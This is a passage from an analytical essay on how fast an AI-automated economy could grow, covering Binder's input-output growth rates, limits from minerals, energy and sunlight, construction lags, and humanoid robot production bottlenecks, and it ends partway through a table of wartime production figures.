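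Some of Binder's readers asked what the extra output would be for, and one wondered who would buy a car every other day. Others suggested arms races or vast projects to remake the world to fit an ideology. Binder estimates that giving everybody the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Meeting that demand could sustain growth for a while, but an economy that doubles every year grows tenfold in less than three and a half years. After that, such rapid growth would depend on new wants, such as the custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care he mentions, or on governments and firms that want industrial power for its own sake.

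### Starting from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The actual one would have to get there first.

A simple formula gives a feel for how long this would take. Suppose investors put a share f of GDP each year into fully automated factories, which reinvest everything they produce and so grow at the Von Neumann rate g. If the rest of the economy keeps producing Y a year, the automated capital stock K follows

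dK/dt = gK + fY.

Starting from nothing, it reaches

K(t) = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

These factories produce K/κ a year. Total output has doubled when they produce as much as the old economy, that is, when K = κY. Setting the two expressions for K equal and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + κg/f).

About 13% of American GDP goes into buildings, equipment and other physical capital. With κ = 3 and g = 0.6, redirecting all of this investment to automated factories doubles output in 4.5 years, while redirecting only 0.1% of GDP takes 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about 5 and 12 years, respectively.

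Cutting the investment 130-fold therefore adds only eight years, because most of the automated sector's growth comes from reinvesting its own output. I trust the five-year figure more than the twelve-year one. A tenth of a percent of American GDP is about $30 billion a year, which would have to pay to start everything from mines to chip factories. Very small versions of those industries would be inefficient, if they could run at all, but the formula has them growing at full speed from the first day. The ratio of 3, however, is conservative. A sector that reinvests everything and grows at 0.6 a year must have a ratio of about 1.5, and with that value the 13% case takes about three and a half years.

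Binder also modelled the transition industry by industry, using tables simplified to 71 sectors. In the model, a planner decides how much each industry produces and invests. People keep consuming what they consume now, and all other output goes into expansion. Whatever the eventual aim, the planner does best by first moving towards the mix of industries that grows fastest, and switching to the goods people want only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by taking the motorway even if it is out of the way.

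Machinery and metals output double within months, because today's production is small compared with what rapid growth needs. Energy is the slowest of the key industries. It already makes up a large part of the economy, so there is little slack to redirect, and power stations take a lot of capital. Since everything needs energy, Binder uses it as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years after full automation energy output reaches each multiple of its starting level:

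| Case | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants used as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and compute at central cost, plants used as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and compute at central cost, plants staffed around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With round-the-clock staffing, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly the right mix and grows close to its maximum rate.

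On this path, consumption stands still while the savings rate passes 60% in the second year and approaches 90% in the fourth. Binder concedes that no real economy would hold consumption down for so long. With a savings rate of 50% and half a year's construction lag, the first doubling of energy output takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Saving more than about 70% does not help, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster.

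Stripping existing buildings for parts would not help much either. Even if the planner could recover an unrealistically high share of their value, the first doubling would come only a few months sooner. Most existing capital is either already in use or in forms such as houses, which can't be used to make steel.

### Methods designed for machines

All of these calculations keep the production methods of 2017, which made sense when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. Binder thinks these methods suit a robot economy badly and that better ones would make growth considerably faster. In a later part of the series, he puts the maximum growth rate at between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months, with no new technology beyond automation.

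The simplest change is to stop paying for things robots don't need, such as offices, canteens, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. When plants run around the clock and AI has shortened construction times, leaving these out raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

AI could also improve management. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the spread between plants, since the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error.

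Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense at an interest rate of 5%, but in an economy that doubles every year, output would grow about a billionfold over the machine's life, so its later service would be worth very little. Finally, robots would do a worker's job for about 8% of the current wage, so it would be worth using more labour and less specialised machinery. With all four changes, the rate reaches 1.28 to 1.41 a year.

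Older production methods offer a further gain. The Von Neumann rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, even as the country has become far richer. Firms have replaced workers with machines, which raises output per worker but also the amount of capital needed for each unit of output. Binder suggests that a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and modest equipment could suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. He lets 97 industries choose among methods from five different years, starting with 1947. Together with leaner buildings, better management and less durable equipment, this gives a rate of 1.69 to 1.84 a year.

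The case for dropping offices and canteens is strong, but the evidence for the other gains is weaker. Binder took his limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be from estimates by the AI system Claude, and he says no measurements support them. He has not recalculated the effect of ore depletion for the new mix of methods. Because goods are hard to compare across seventy years, he also left about three-quarters of the industries out of that comparison.

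### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research institute Forethought, described a similar process in three stages and called it an industrial explosion. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, restates the three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It might, for instance, guide an inexperienced electrician through a difficult repair. In the second, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories without human labour. The last is atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble products atom by atom.

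Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots would at first take about a year to double their numbers, which is close to Binder's figure for the whole economy. Their second stage corresponds to his calculation, and the agreement gives some support to the arithmetic. But all three assume full automation, so the agreement isn't evidence for that assumption.

Binder's transition begins on the day full automation arrives, while Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to raise output through human workers first. If they are right, industry may have expanded considerably by the time robots take over, and the first doubling would come sooner than Binder's tables imply. Binder also leaves atomically precise manufacturing out of his estimates. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits natural resources might set, but growth that fast depends on technology nobody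 has built.

### Testing the assumptions

The case for fast growth depends mostly on full automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. But Binder writes that current AI systems are not close to doing everything a person can do, and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job. He expects robots to follow quickly once AI can do all remote work, since surgeons and submarine crews have long done skilled physical tasks through remote-controlled machines.

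His calculation requires only that mines, factories, power stations and building sites be automated. People could go on working as doctors, lawyers and babysitters. Even if one production task in 20 still needed people, he argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

This answers the weak-link objection well for the first few years, but it assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task were repairing chip-making equipment, for example, most of them would need long training. Twentyfold growth also takes only a little over four doublings. After that, the explosion continues only if AI has by then learned to do the last tasks, which Binder thinks is likely.

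The tables also describe industries at their present size, and the calculation assumes that an industry ten times as large needs exactly ten times the inputs. Larger industries often find savings, which Binder ignores, but they may also have to use worse sites and less convenient supplies. Land doesn't appear in the capital data at all. Leontief's steel projection covered five years of fairly ordinary change, so its success is weak evidence that the method works for an economy in which machinery's share of output rises 16-fold. The data list 398 industries but have capital figures for only about 70 groups of them, and every industry within a group gets the same ratio of capital to output.

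Leaving out foreign trade is reasonable when modelling the whole world, but less so for a single country. The United States imports many components, but the baseline calculation assumes it makes all of them at home by American methods. The transition model keeps existing trade and assumes that every expansion depends on domestic industry. A country that could import machine tools would get through the early years faster, unless every other country wanted them too. When a reader asked about China, Binder replied that he couldn't find reliable data but expected a somewhat higher rate, because Chinese industry uses more labour.

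The planner is a bigger simplification, because it knows what every industry will need for years ahead and never builds the wrong thing. Binder expects that in a market, investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction work until idle factories start up and people move into factory jobs. High prices would attract investment, but a firm that builds a machine-tool factory is betting that other firms will keep expanding. If reinvestment slowed, orders for new machinery would fall much further than the rest of the economy, and investors who remembered earlier booms would hesitate. Governments could also refuse permission to build, though Binder argues that a ban in one place would send the factories and profits elsewhere.

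One reader of the series suspected that advanced chips would limit growth, because chipmaking is complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by adding capacity. He admitted that he hadn't looked at the question in detail and that a chip shortage might not show up in his tables, because chips are counted within a larger sector. The reader was unconvinced, and with reason, since an input that makes up a small share of total cost can still limit production.

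Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum, and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, since Binder's calculation gives no probability that AI will automate mines and building sites, or that people will choose to reinvest most of what those produce. If both happened, his figures would make growth as slow as 2 or 3% a year unlikely, unless some input proved far harder to expand than the 2017 tables suggest.

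## Materials and energy: fixed limits and rising costs

Minerals and fuels are the inputs most likely to prove harder to expand than the 2017 tables suggest, but "scarcity" can mean three things. A fixed total, such as the Earth's land or the sunlight that falls on it, limits how large the economy can get. A rising cost of extraction slows growth, because companies use the best deposits first and each new tonne takes more machinery than the last. A shortage of mines or plants can happen even when ore is plentiful, and it lasts only until somebody builds more. The shortages of grid equipment that data-centre builders have met since 2024 are of this third kind.

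All three could affect copper. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of it in all of history, and nearly all of that is still in use. Enough ore exists to double the amount in use, but it is of lower grade. At the current 23 million tonnes a year, mining that much again would take 35 years, so doing it in one year would take about 35 times today's mining capacity. An automated economy could start with less new copper, since it wouldn't need to duplicate the wiring in every house.

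### A fixed resource with a small share

Suppose a resource with a fixed annual supply earns 5% of income, and let K stand for all the other inputs, which machines can produce. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the resource and K, is 1, output is K^0.95, so a hundredfold rise in K raises output about 79 times and the resource hardly limits growth. If σ is 0.5, the same rise in K raises output only about 17 times, and the ceiling formula for complementary inputs gives a maximum of 20 times the starting output.

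The difference is small at first. After a tenfold rise in K, output is 8.9 times its starting level with σ at 1 and 6.9 times with σ at 0.5. After a hundredfold rise with σ at 0.5, 84% of income goes to the resource, and another 10% of K adds only about 1.5% to output. If K doubled every year, it would rise a hundredfold in under seven years.

Land and sunlight fit this example, because using them this year leaves just as much for next year. Oil doesn't.

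### When a resource runs down

In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, warned of the exhaustion of natural resources. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow, and Joseph Stiglitz responded in a 1974 journal symposium by asking whether people could maintain their consumption while the use of an exhaustible resource shrank towards zero. *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources* (Stiglitz, 1974) listed three forces that might make this possible: technical change, the replacement of resources by capital, and increasing returns to scale, which mean that doubling every input more than doubles output.

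Groth (2007), in *A New-Growth Perspective on Non-Renewable Resources*, combines their papers into one model. With σ at 1, it is

Y = A × K^α × L^β × R^γ,

where R is the year's use of the resource and α, β and γ are the income shares of capital, labour and the resource. All the years' R together can't exceed the original stock.

Solow showed that, even without technical progress, consumption can stay constant forever if capital's output elasticity, α, is larger than the resource's, γ. If the economy invests the same amount every year and nothing wears out, capital grows in proportion to time, t. Output then stays level if resource use falls in proportion to t^(−α/γ), and total resource use over all time is finite only if α/γ is above 1. In practice α is several times γ, so the condition looks easy to meet. The highest constant level of consumption comes from investing exactly what the resource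 earns, which economists call Hartwick's rule. Resources' *Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* states the general idea that society has to replace the resources it uses up with something else.

But the formula seems to let capital replace the resource too easily. With α at 0.3 and γ at 0.05, doubling the capital stock makes up for a 98% cut in the resource. It is hard to picture twice the machinery running on a sixty-fourth of the fuel. In *The Role of Technological Change*, Ayres and Miller (1980) built a more physical model, in which capital contains some of the resource and needs more of it to replace what wears out. Knowledge can make the resource go further in their model, but only up to a limit. Even in Solow's version, consumption must eventually fall if capital wears out or the population grows, unless technology improves.

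With technical progress, consumption per person can grow at the long-run rate

(τ − γ(n + u))/(1 − α),

where τ is TFP growth, n is population growth and u is the fraction of the remaining resource that the economy extracts each year. Suppose τ and n are both 1% and u is 2%. With the same α and γ as before, the term in γ then takes about 0.2 percentage points off growth. If AI raised τ to 10%, it would still take off only 0.2 points. A higher u means lower long-run growth, so a boom that depends on rapid extraction can't last.

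The outlook is much worse if σ is below 1. Output per unit of the resource then has a maximum, so output falls to zero as the resource runs out, however much capital there is. Increasing returns to scale don't change this. Only technology that uses the resource more efficiently can help, and efficiency has to improve at least as fast as resource use falls. Groth gives the example of power stations, which burned nearly seven pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1900 and less than one in the 1960s, an improvement of about 3% a year. For output to keep growing by 30% a year on a shrinking supply, efficiency would have to improve by more than 30% a year.

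Dasgupta and Heal also considered a single discovery, at an uncertain date, that would make the resource unnecessary, such as a lasting source of energy. AI might make such a discovery happen sooner, but people would still have to build the new power stations.

We can't determine from past data which case applies. In a chapter for Smith's *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), Stiglitz pointed out that if σ were far below 1, the share of income going to scarce resources should have risen rapidly. Yet land's share had fallen from as much as half to far less, even though there were many more people per acre. Groth notes that resource-saving technology can keep the share from rising even when σ is below 1. He also cites a review that found the evidence on substitution between capital and energy inconclusive.

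In the long-run version of these models, resource use shrinks every year, whereas in an industrial explosion it would rise with output, at least at first. The models are therefore a better guide to whether growth could last than to its first few doublings, which depend on how much worse each new deposit is than the last.

### Poorer ore

Binder estimates the cost of worse deposits by assuming that the capital needed per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore grade, the share of the rock that is metal. At half the grade, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% now. He estimates that the poorest ore in use would be about 0.37% copper in an economy twice today's size, 0.25% at five times and 0.15% at ten times.

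At concentrations below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Its atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and freeing them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting copper from separate grains.

The table shows how many times more capital each tonne would need, without better technology or substitution:

| Metal | Economy 2× | Economy 5× | Economy 10× |
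|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (for magnets) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium (for making hydrogen) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Binder then raises the capital needs of mining and drilling in his input-output model. With plants staffed around the clock, growth starts at 0.79 a year and falls as follows:

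| Capital needs rise in | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All extraction | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Realistic increases in the capital needed to extract metals would lower growth by only about 0.02. These increases are about two- to threefold for the copper group and 1.5-fold for iron and other ores. The effect is small because mining is only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital, and most of the metal that a fast-growing economy needs is iron. Even if all extraction needed ten times the capital, output would double every 2.2 years, and with a twentyfold increase it would still grow by about 18% a year. Rising costs on this scale can't support the strong conclusion that growth will stay close to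 its historical rate.

The metal figures may be too low for two reasons. First, as ore gets poorer, Binder raises only the capital that mines need, but poorer ore also takes more energy. In Chilean copper mines, grades fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013 and energy use rose by 46%. Second, his model never runs out of ore. If copper use rose in step with output, an economy ten times as large would need another 7.2 billion tonnes of copper, but he puts all copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion tonnes. At his overall growth rate of 0.59 a year, the economy would grow tenfold in about four years.

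### Oil and the switch to electricity

Oil would run short sooner. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that around 500 billion of the barrels used went into building today's capital stock.

In the main text of his post, he says that a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the oil, but in an appendix he says that oil can't support much more than a doubling. The difference seems to come from whether he counts uses such as lorries and plastics. Building three more capital stocks at 500 billion barrels each would use up the remaining 1,500 billion and leave nothing for those uses. When he includes them, each extra capital stock takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and the oil runs out when the economy is about two and a half to three times its present size.

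Natural gas would last until the economy was roughly eight to ten times larger, and coal would last longer. Firms already make liquid fuel from both, so diesel engines could keep running without cheap oil. But Binder thinks burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so he also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity.

He replaces the whole grid with one technology at a time and moves all other uses of fossil fuel to electricity. One unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines do. The resulting growth rates depend on how far equipment costs fall:

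| Source of electricity | 2023 costs | Projected 2030 costs | Projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, no storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

At 2030 costs, nuclear power and solar power with batteries each allow growth of 0.45 to 0.50 a year, a doubling time of about a year and a half. The solar figure is on the high side because it assumes only four hours of storage, which won't last through a night. Wind allows faster growth, but it also needs backup, and the calculation leaves out extra transmission lines.

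Binder's overall growth rate of 0.59 a year assumes that extraction needs only twice as much capital, and these results are worse than that. Doubling the capital gives a rate of 0.70, which construction lags reduce to 0.59. If lags slowed growth in the nuclear and battery cases by the same proportion, it would be about 0.4 a year, and output would double in roughly 1.7 years instead of 1.2.

### Energy use and incoming sunlight

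Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,361 watts per square metre, which comes to about 173,000 terawatts over the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun. This is about 9,000 times the average rate at which people use energy, roughly 19 terawatts.

Clouds, ice and the ground reflect nearly a third of incoming sunlight, and much of the rest falls on oceans. A more practical limit is the output of solar panels covering a tenth of the world's land and turning a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. With average sunlight of about 180 watts per square metre at ground level, they would produce around 500 terawatts, some 25 times present energy use. This comparison understates the useful energy, since a unit of electricity can do the work of several units of fuel. But the panels would take up a lot of land, and they need space between them.

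The time this allows depends on the growth rate. If energy use rises in step with output, the table gives the number of years until it reaches each level:

| Annual growth | 25 times present use | All incoming sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 109 | 308 |
| 10% | 34 | 96 |
| 57% (0.45 a year, compounding continuously) | 7 | 20 |

In his chapter of the book Smith edited, Stiglitz set aside thermodynamic limits because he was concerned with the more immediate future. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, one of the founders of ecological economics, objected in the same book that the problem of resources concerns the entire future. At 3% growth, those limits would arrive in a later century than the one Stiglitz was considering. An industrial explosion would reach them within one working life, and energy use would then have to level off unless industry had moved into space.

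### Aluminium for copper

Aluminium can replace copper in wires. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and that most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium wire conducts 61% as well as a copper wire of the same cross-section, so it needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to conduct equally well. The thicker wire still weighs about half as much because aluminium is a third as dense as copper.

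Aluminium's extra bulk matters more inside machines. Binder estimates that motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times larger and heavier than copper ones for the same output, which is inconvenient in a factory but could be a serious drawback in a robot's wrist. He expects most electrical uses to switch to aluminium if copper gets expensive enough.

Aluminium also needs a great deal of electricity, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Replacing all 23 million tonnes of copper that mines produce in a year would take half that weight of aluminium, 11.5 million tonnes, and about 170 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly the annual output of 20 large nuclear reactors. It would also require new power stations and smelters, new motor designs and winding equipment, and wider cable ducts in buildings. Switching to aluminium would therefore replace a shortage of ore with a need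 for more capital and energy, both of which an automated economy can expand.

Other substitutions reduce performance. Dysprosium helps the strongest permanent magnets withstand high temperatures. Ferrite magnets contain no dysprosium, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size, so a designer who needs a compact motor might do better to pay for the metal. Miners could produce more dysprosium, but they would have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in other rare earths and discard most of them.

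Iridium is a more hopeful case. Electrolysers split water to make hydrogen, and one kind needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt of capacity. The world produces only seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year, enough for fewer than 20 gigawatts, but alkaline electrolysers don't need any.

A low σ for copper or iridium therefore doesn't by itself imply a low ceiling on output, because designers can often avoid the metal altogether. Firms can switch from one energy source to another and waste less energy, but they can't avoid it altogether, because every factory needs some.

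### Would rapid growth soon exhaust "everything"?

Fukuyama's claim that 10% annual growth would soon use up farmland, water, energy and nearly everything else is partly right. If resource use rose in step with output, recoverable oil would run out in about 10 to 15 years. Gas supply would become a serious problem after a little over 20 years. Copper use would be ten times today's after 24 years, and by then known and expected ore couldn't meet it.

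But iron, aluminium and lithium would still be plentiful at that point, and sunlight would provide about 900 times the energy used. Giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's output. The planet couldn't supply that with today's reliance on oil and copper, but Binder's figures suggest that it could supply the energy and metals if machinery were electric and wiring were aluminium.

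Binder's capital data don't include land, so farmland and water need separate evidence. People don't eat ten times as much when they become ten times richer, and Groth notes that the share of spending on farm and industrial products falls as incomes rise. Meat and biofuels could still increase demand for land considerably. Desalination can supply fresh water, but it requires energy and capital.

### Environmental damage

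The amount of a resource left in the ground can be a poor guide to how much people can safely use, as with coal. Binder estimates that building today's capital stock used about 130 billion tonnes of coal, out of more than 10,000 billion recoverable tonnes. Burning another 130 billion tonnes would release very roughly 300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or seven to eight years of current global fossil-fuel emissions. An economy that doubled every year using the same methods would release that much in a single year.

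Markets also respond to the two problems differently. When oil runs short, its price rises, which gives buyers a reason to use less. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so polluters don't face a rising price as it fills with carbon dioxide. Stiglitz argued in his chapter for Smith that oil and iron might not need government intervention but that air and water inevitably do. Without intervention, pollution could do great harm while measured growth stayed high for years. Intervening, however, might slow growth long before any mineral ran out.

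Mining also causes local damage that rises faster than output. At a grade of 0.5%, producing 23 million tonnes of copper requires digging up at least 4.6 billion tonnes of ore. Producing five times as much copper at half that grade would require ten times as much ore, nearly all of which would end up as waste.

Even clean energy has an environmental limit, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly redirect heat that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but nuclear power adds new heat. If nuclear plants supplied a hundred times today's energy use, the extra heat would average nearly 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about the same as the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At a growth rate of 0.5 a year, energy use would reach that level in just over nine years.

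## Time: construction, factory ramp-up and steps that cannot be hurried

Even with plenty of metal, energy and machinery, people or robots would still need time to build and test things. Money or better planning can shorten some of these steps. Others depend on how fast a chemical reaction runs or a cell divides, or require seeing one result before choosing what to do next.

A single project can contain both avoidable delays and steps that are hard to shorten. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, describe a protein-engineering project in which AI helped to test the proteins and learn from the results. Such projects normally take 6 to 12 months, and this one took six, including shipping delays. Its developers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and that a laboratory running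 without a break could finish in one or two weeks. By these estimates, better organisation could remove most of the six months, but the last week or two would be much harder to remove.

### Time to build and the price of haste

Kydland and Prescott's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982) put construction time into a model of the whole economy. In the model, new productive capital takes more than one period to construct, a feature economists call time to build, so firms commit resources well before they get any output. The model was meant to explain booms and recessions, and it fitted American data surprisingly well for such a simple model. A 1985 follow-up with the same title, by another researcher, estimated a very similar model and left much of the variation in investment unexplained. Time to build may therefore explain recessions poorly, but the construction delay itself is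 easy to observe.

*Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Christiano and Todd, 1996) cites a 1960 survey of large industrial projects, which took 22 months on average from the first plans to completion. Planning took the first seven months, while architects drew up designs and firms arranged finance and applied for permits. Firms spend little in this phase. In another group of 25 projects, each spent less than 5% of its budget in the first three months after the board approved it. AI might finish the drawings in a day, but banks and local authorities would still need time to decide on the loans and permits. Even if AI eliminated all seven months of planning, the average project would still take 15 months.

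Firms can often pay to go faster. Adjustment costs are the extra costs of expanding quickly, such as overtime, rushed orders and mistakes by new staff. A common formula makes them rise with the square of the speed:

extra cost per year = (φ/2) × g² × K,

where K is the capital stock, g is its growth rate and φ measures how expensive haste is. Suppose φ is 2. A firm that expands by 5% a year then pays an extra 5% for each new machine, while one that expands by 50% a year pays an extra 50%.

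In the one-good economy, if people save everything, growth now has to satisfy

g + δ + (φ/2) × g² = 1/κ.

With depreciation of 5% and a capital-output ratio of 1.64, growth without adjustment costs is 0.56 a year, the same as in Binder's central case. With φ at 2, growth falls to 0.40 and output doubles every 1.7 years instead of every 1.2. The value of 2 is only illustrative, and we can't use data from ordinary years to estimate how much building quickly would cost in an economy that never stopped building factories.

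### Why delay costs more in a fast economy

If a machine sits on a building site for L years before it produces anything, an economy growing at a continuous annual rate g expands by a factor of e^(gL) in the meantime. Over two years, the economy grows by about 6% if g is 0.03, but to almost five times its size if g is 0.79. Waiting loses much more output in the faster economy because the idle machine could have helped to make many other machines.

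Capital figures already include part of this cost, because investors tie up money during construction. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of capital, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder adds the rest of the cost, which depends on how far growth exceeds the interest rate. Delay slows growth, but slower growth also makes delay less expensive, so he looks for the growth rate at which the two effects are consistent. The table shows the results in growth per year, with plants staffed around the clock and robots and compute at central cost:

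| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

A two-year lag for structures cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.49 a year and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 17 months. Equipment delays slow growth about as much as building delays, since equipment and buildings each make up roughly half of the capital in the fastest-growing economy. Standard machines arrive within weeks of an order, but specialised ones can take more than a year.

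These lags measure the average time that capital sits unused before a factory opens. Builders install the last parts just before opening, so the average piece of capital sits unused for only about half of the construction time. A two-year lag corresponds to about four years of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish one in three to six months.

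Planning hardly affects these growth rates because it ties up so little capital, but firms would have to start early. If the economy doubled every year, a firm that spent seven months planning a factory would have to design it for a market about 50% larger than when planning began.

Lags slow growth more at the start, when the economy still has the wrong mix of industries. In Binder's model of the transition, the first doubling of energy output takes 2.4 years without lags, about four years with average lags of 0.3 to 0.5 years, and 5.6 years with a one-year lag. The delay is several times the length of the lag because the investments depend on each other. A country short of machine tools has to build those before it can equip a turbine factory, and it needs the turbines before it can open a power station.

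His transition model gives every industry the same lag, which understates the lag for energy. Nuclear power stations and large mines usually take much longer to build than car plants, and an economy that needed them urgently would have to wait or find a substitute.

Still, delay alone would have to be enormous to support the strong conclusion. In the one-good economy with a lag of L years, growth satisfies

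(g + δ) × e^(gL) = s/κ.

Suppose growth without any lag would be 79% a year if people saved everything. Cutting that to 10% would take an average lag of about 17 years, and cutting it to 3% would take nearly 80. If people saved only 20% of output, an average lag of about 25 years would hold growth to 3%, but that is still far longer than any ordinary factory takes.

### How fast robot production could grow

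Binder's calculation begins with an economy that robots already run. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, considers an earlier stage, when robots have suddenly become useful but people still have to make them. It assumes unlimited demand and money, and it leaves out AI that directs the expansion and robots that build other robots, either of which could speed up production growth considerably.

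Production is very uneven at present:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (dog-like robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is a poor guide to the future. It starts from a few hundred machines, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Quadrupeds are a more reliable guide because customers buy them for jobs such as inspection and surveillance.

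Firms need factories before they can make many more humanoids. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Binder gives 168 days for building the same plant, which presumably leaves out installing and testing the production line. Denain and Rivière think a robot maker would need at least 6 to 9 months in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although a firm could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

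The number of factories looks manageable. The robot maker Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot factory. At 60% of that target, the factory would make about as many robots per square foot as a car plant makes cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. But RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year now, so it would have to raise its output at least twelvefold to reach even 60% of the target.

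Parts are a tighter limit. Manufacturers already make 7 billion cameras a year, far more than robots would need, but they make relatively few precision reducers. A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Each humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, the type used in heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. That caps production at 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output in 2025, even if humanoids use the entire supply.

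If the supply of reducers grew, other parts would soon run short. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, would each support 1.25 million humanoids a year, and supplies of planetary roller screws would support 1.5 million. The current version of Tesla's Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers adopted similarly dexterous hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Warehouse work may not need such dexterous hands, however.

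Reducers are also much easier to make than chips, because they need precision in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand jumped.

They then suppose that demand does jump at the end of 2027. Firms would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of rapid production by the end of 2030. By then, output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million looks plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

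If each robot did the work of about four full-time employees, as Binder assumes, 10 million robots would do the work of 40 million people, or about a quarter of the American workforce, and 1.5 million robots would do the work of 6 million. Three years is a long wait compared with the minutes it takes to copy the software that controls a robot. But these robots would come from a single year's production, and no country has ever expanded its workforce so quickly.

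### Wartime production as a guide

Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly manufacturers responded to past demand shocks. The table gives the factor by which annual production grew before and after each shock, and the last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
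| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
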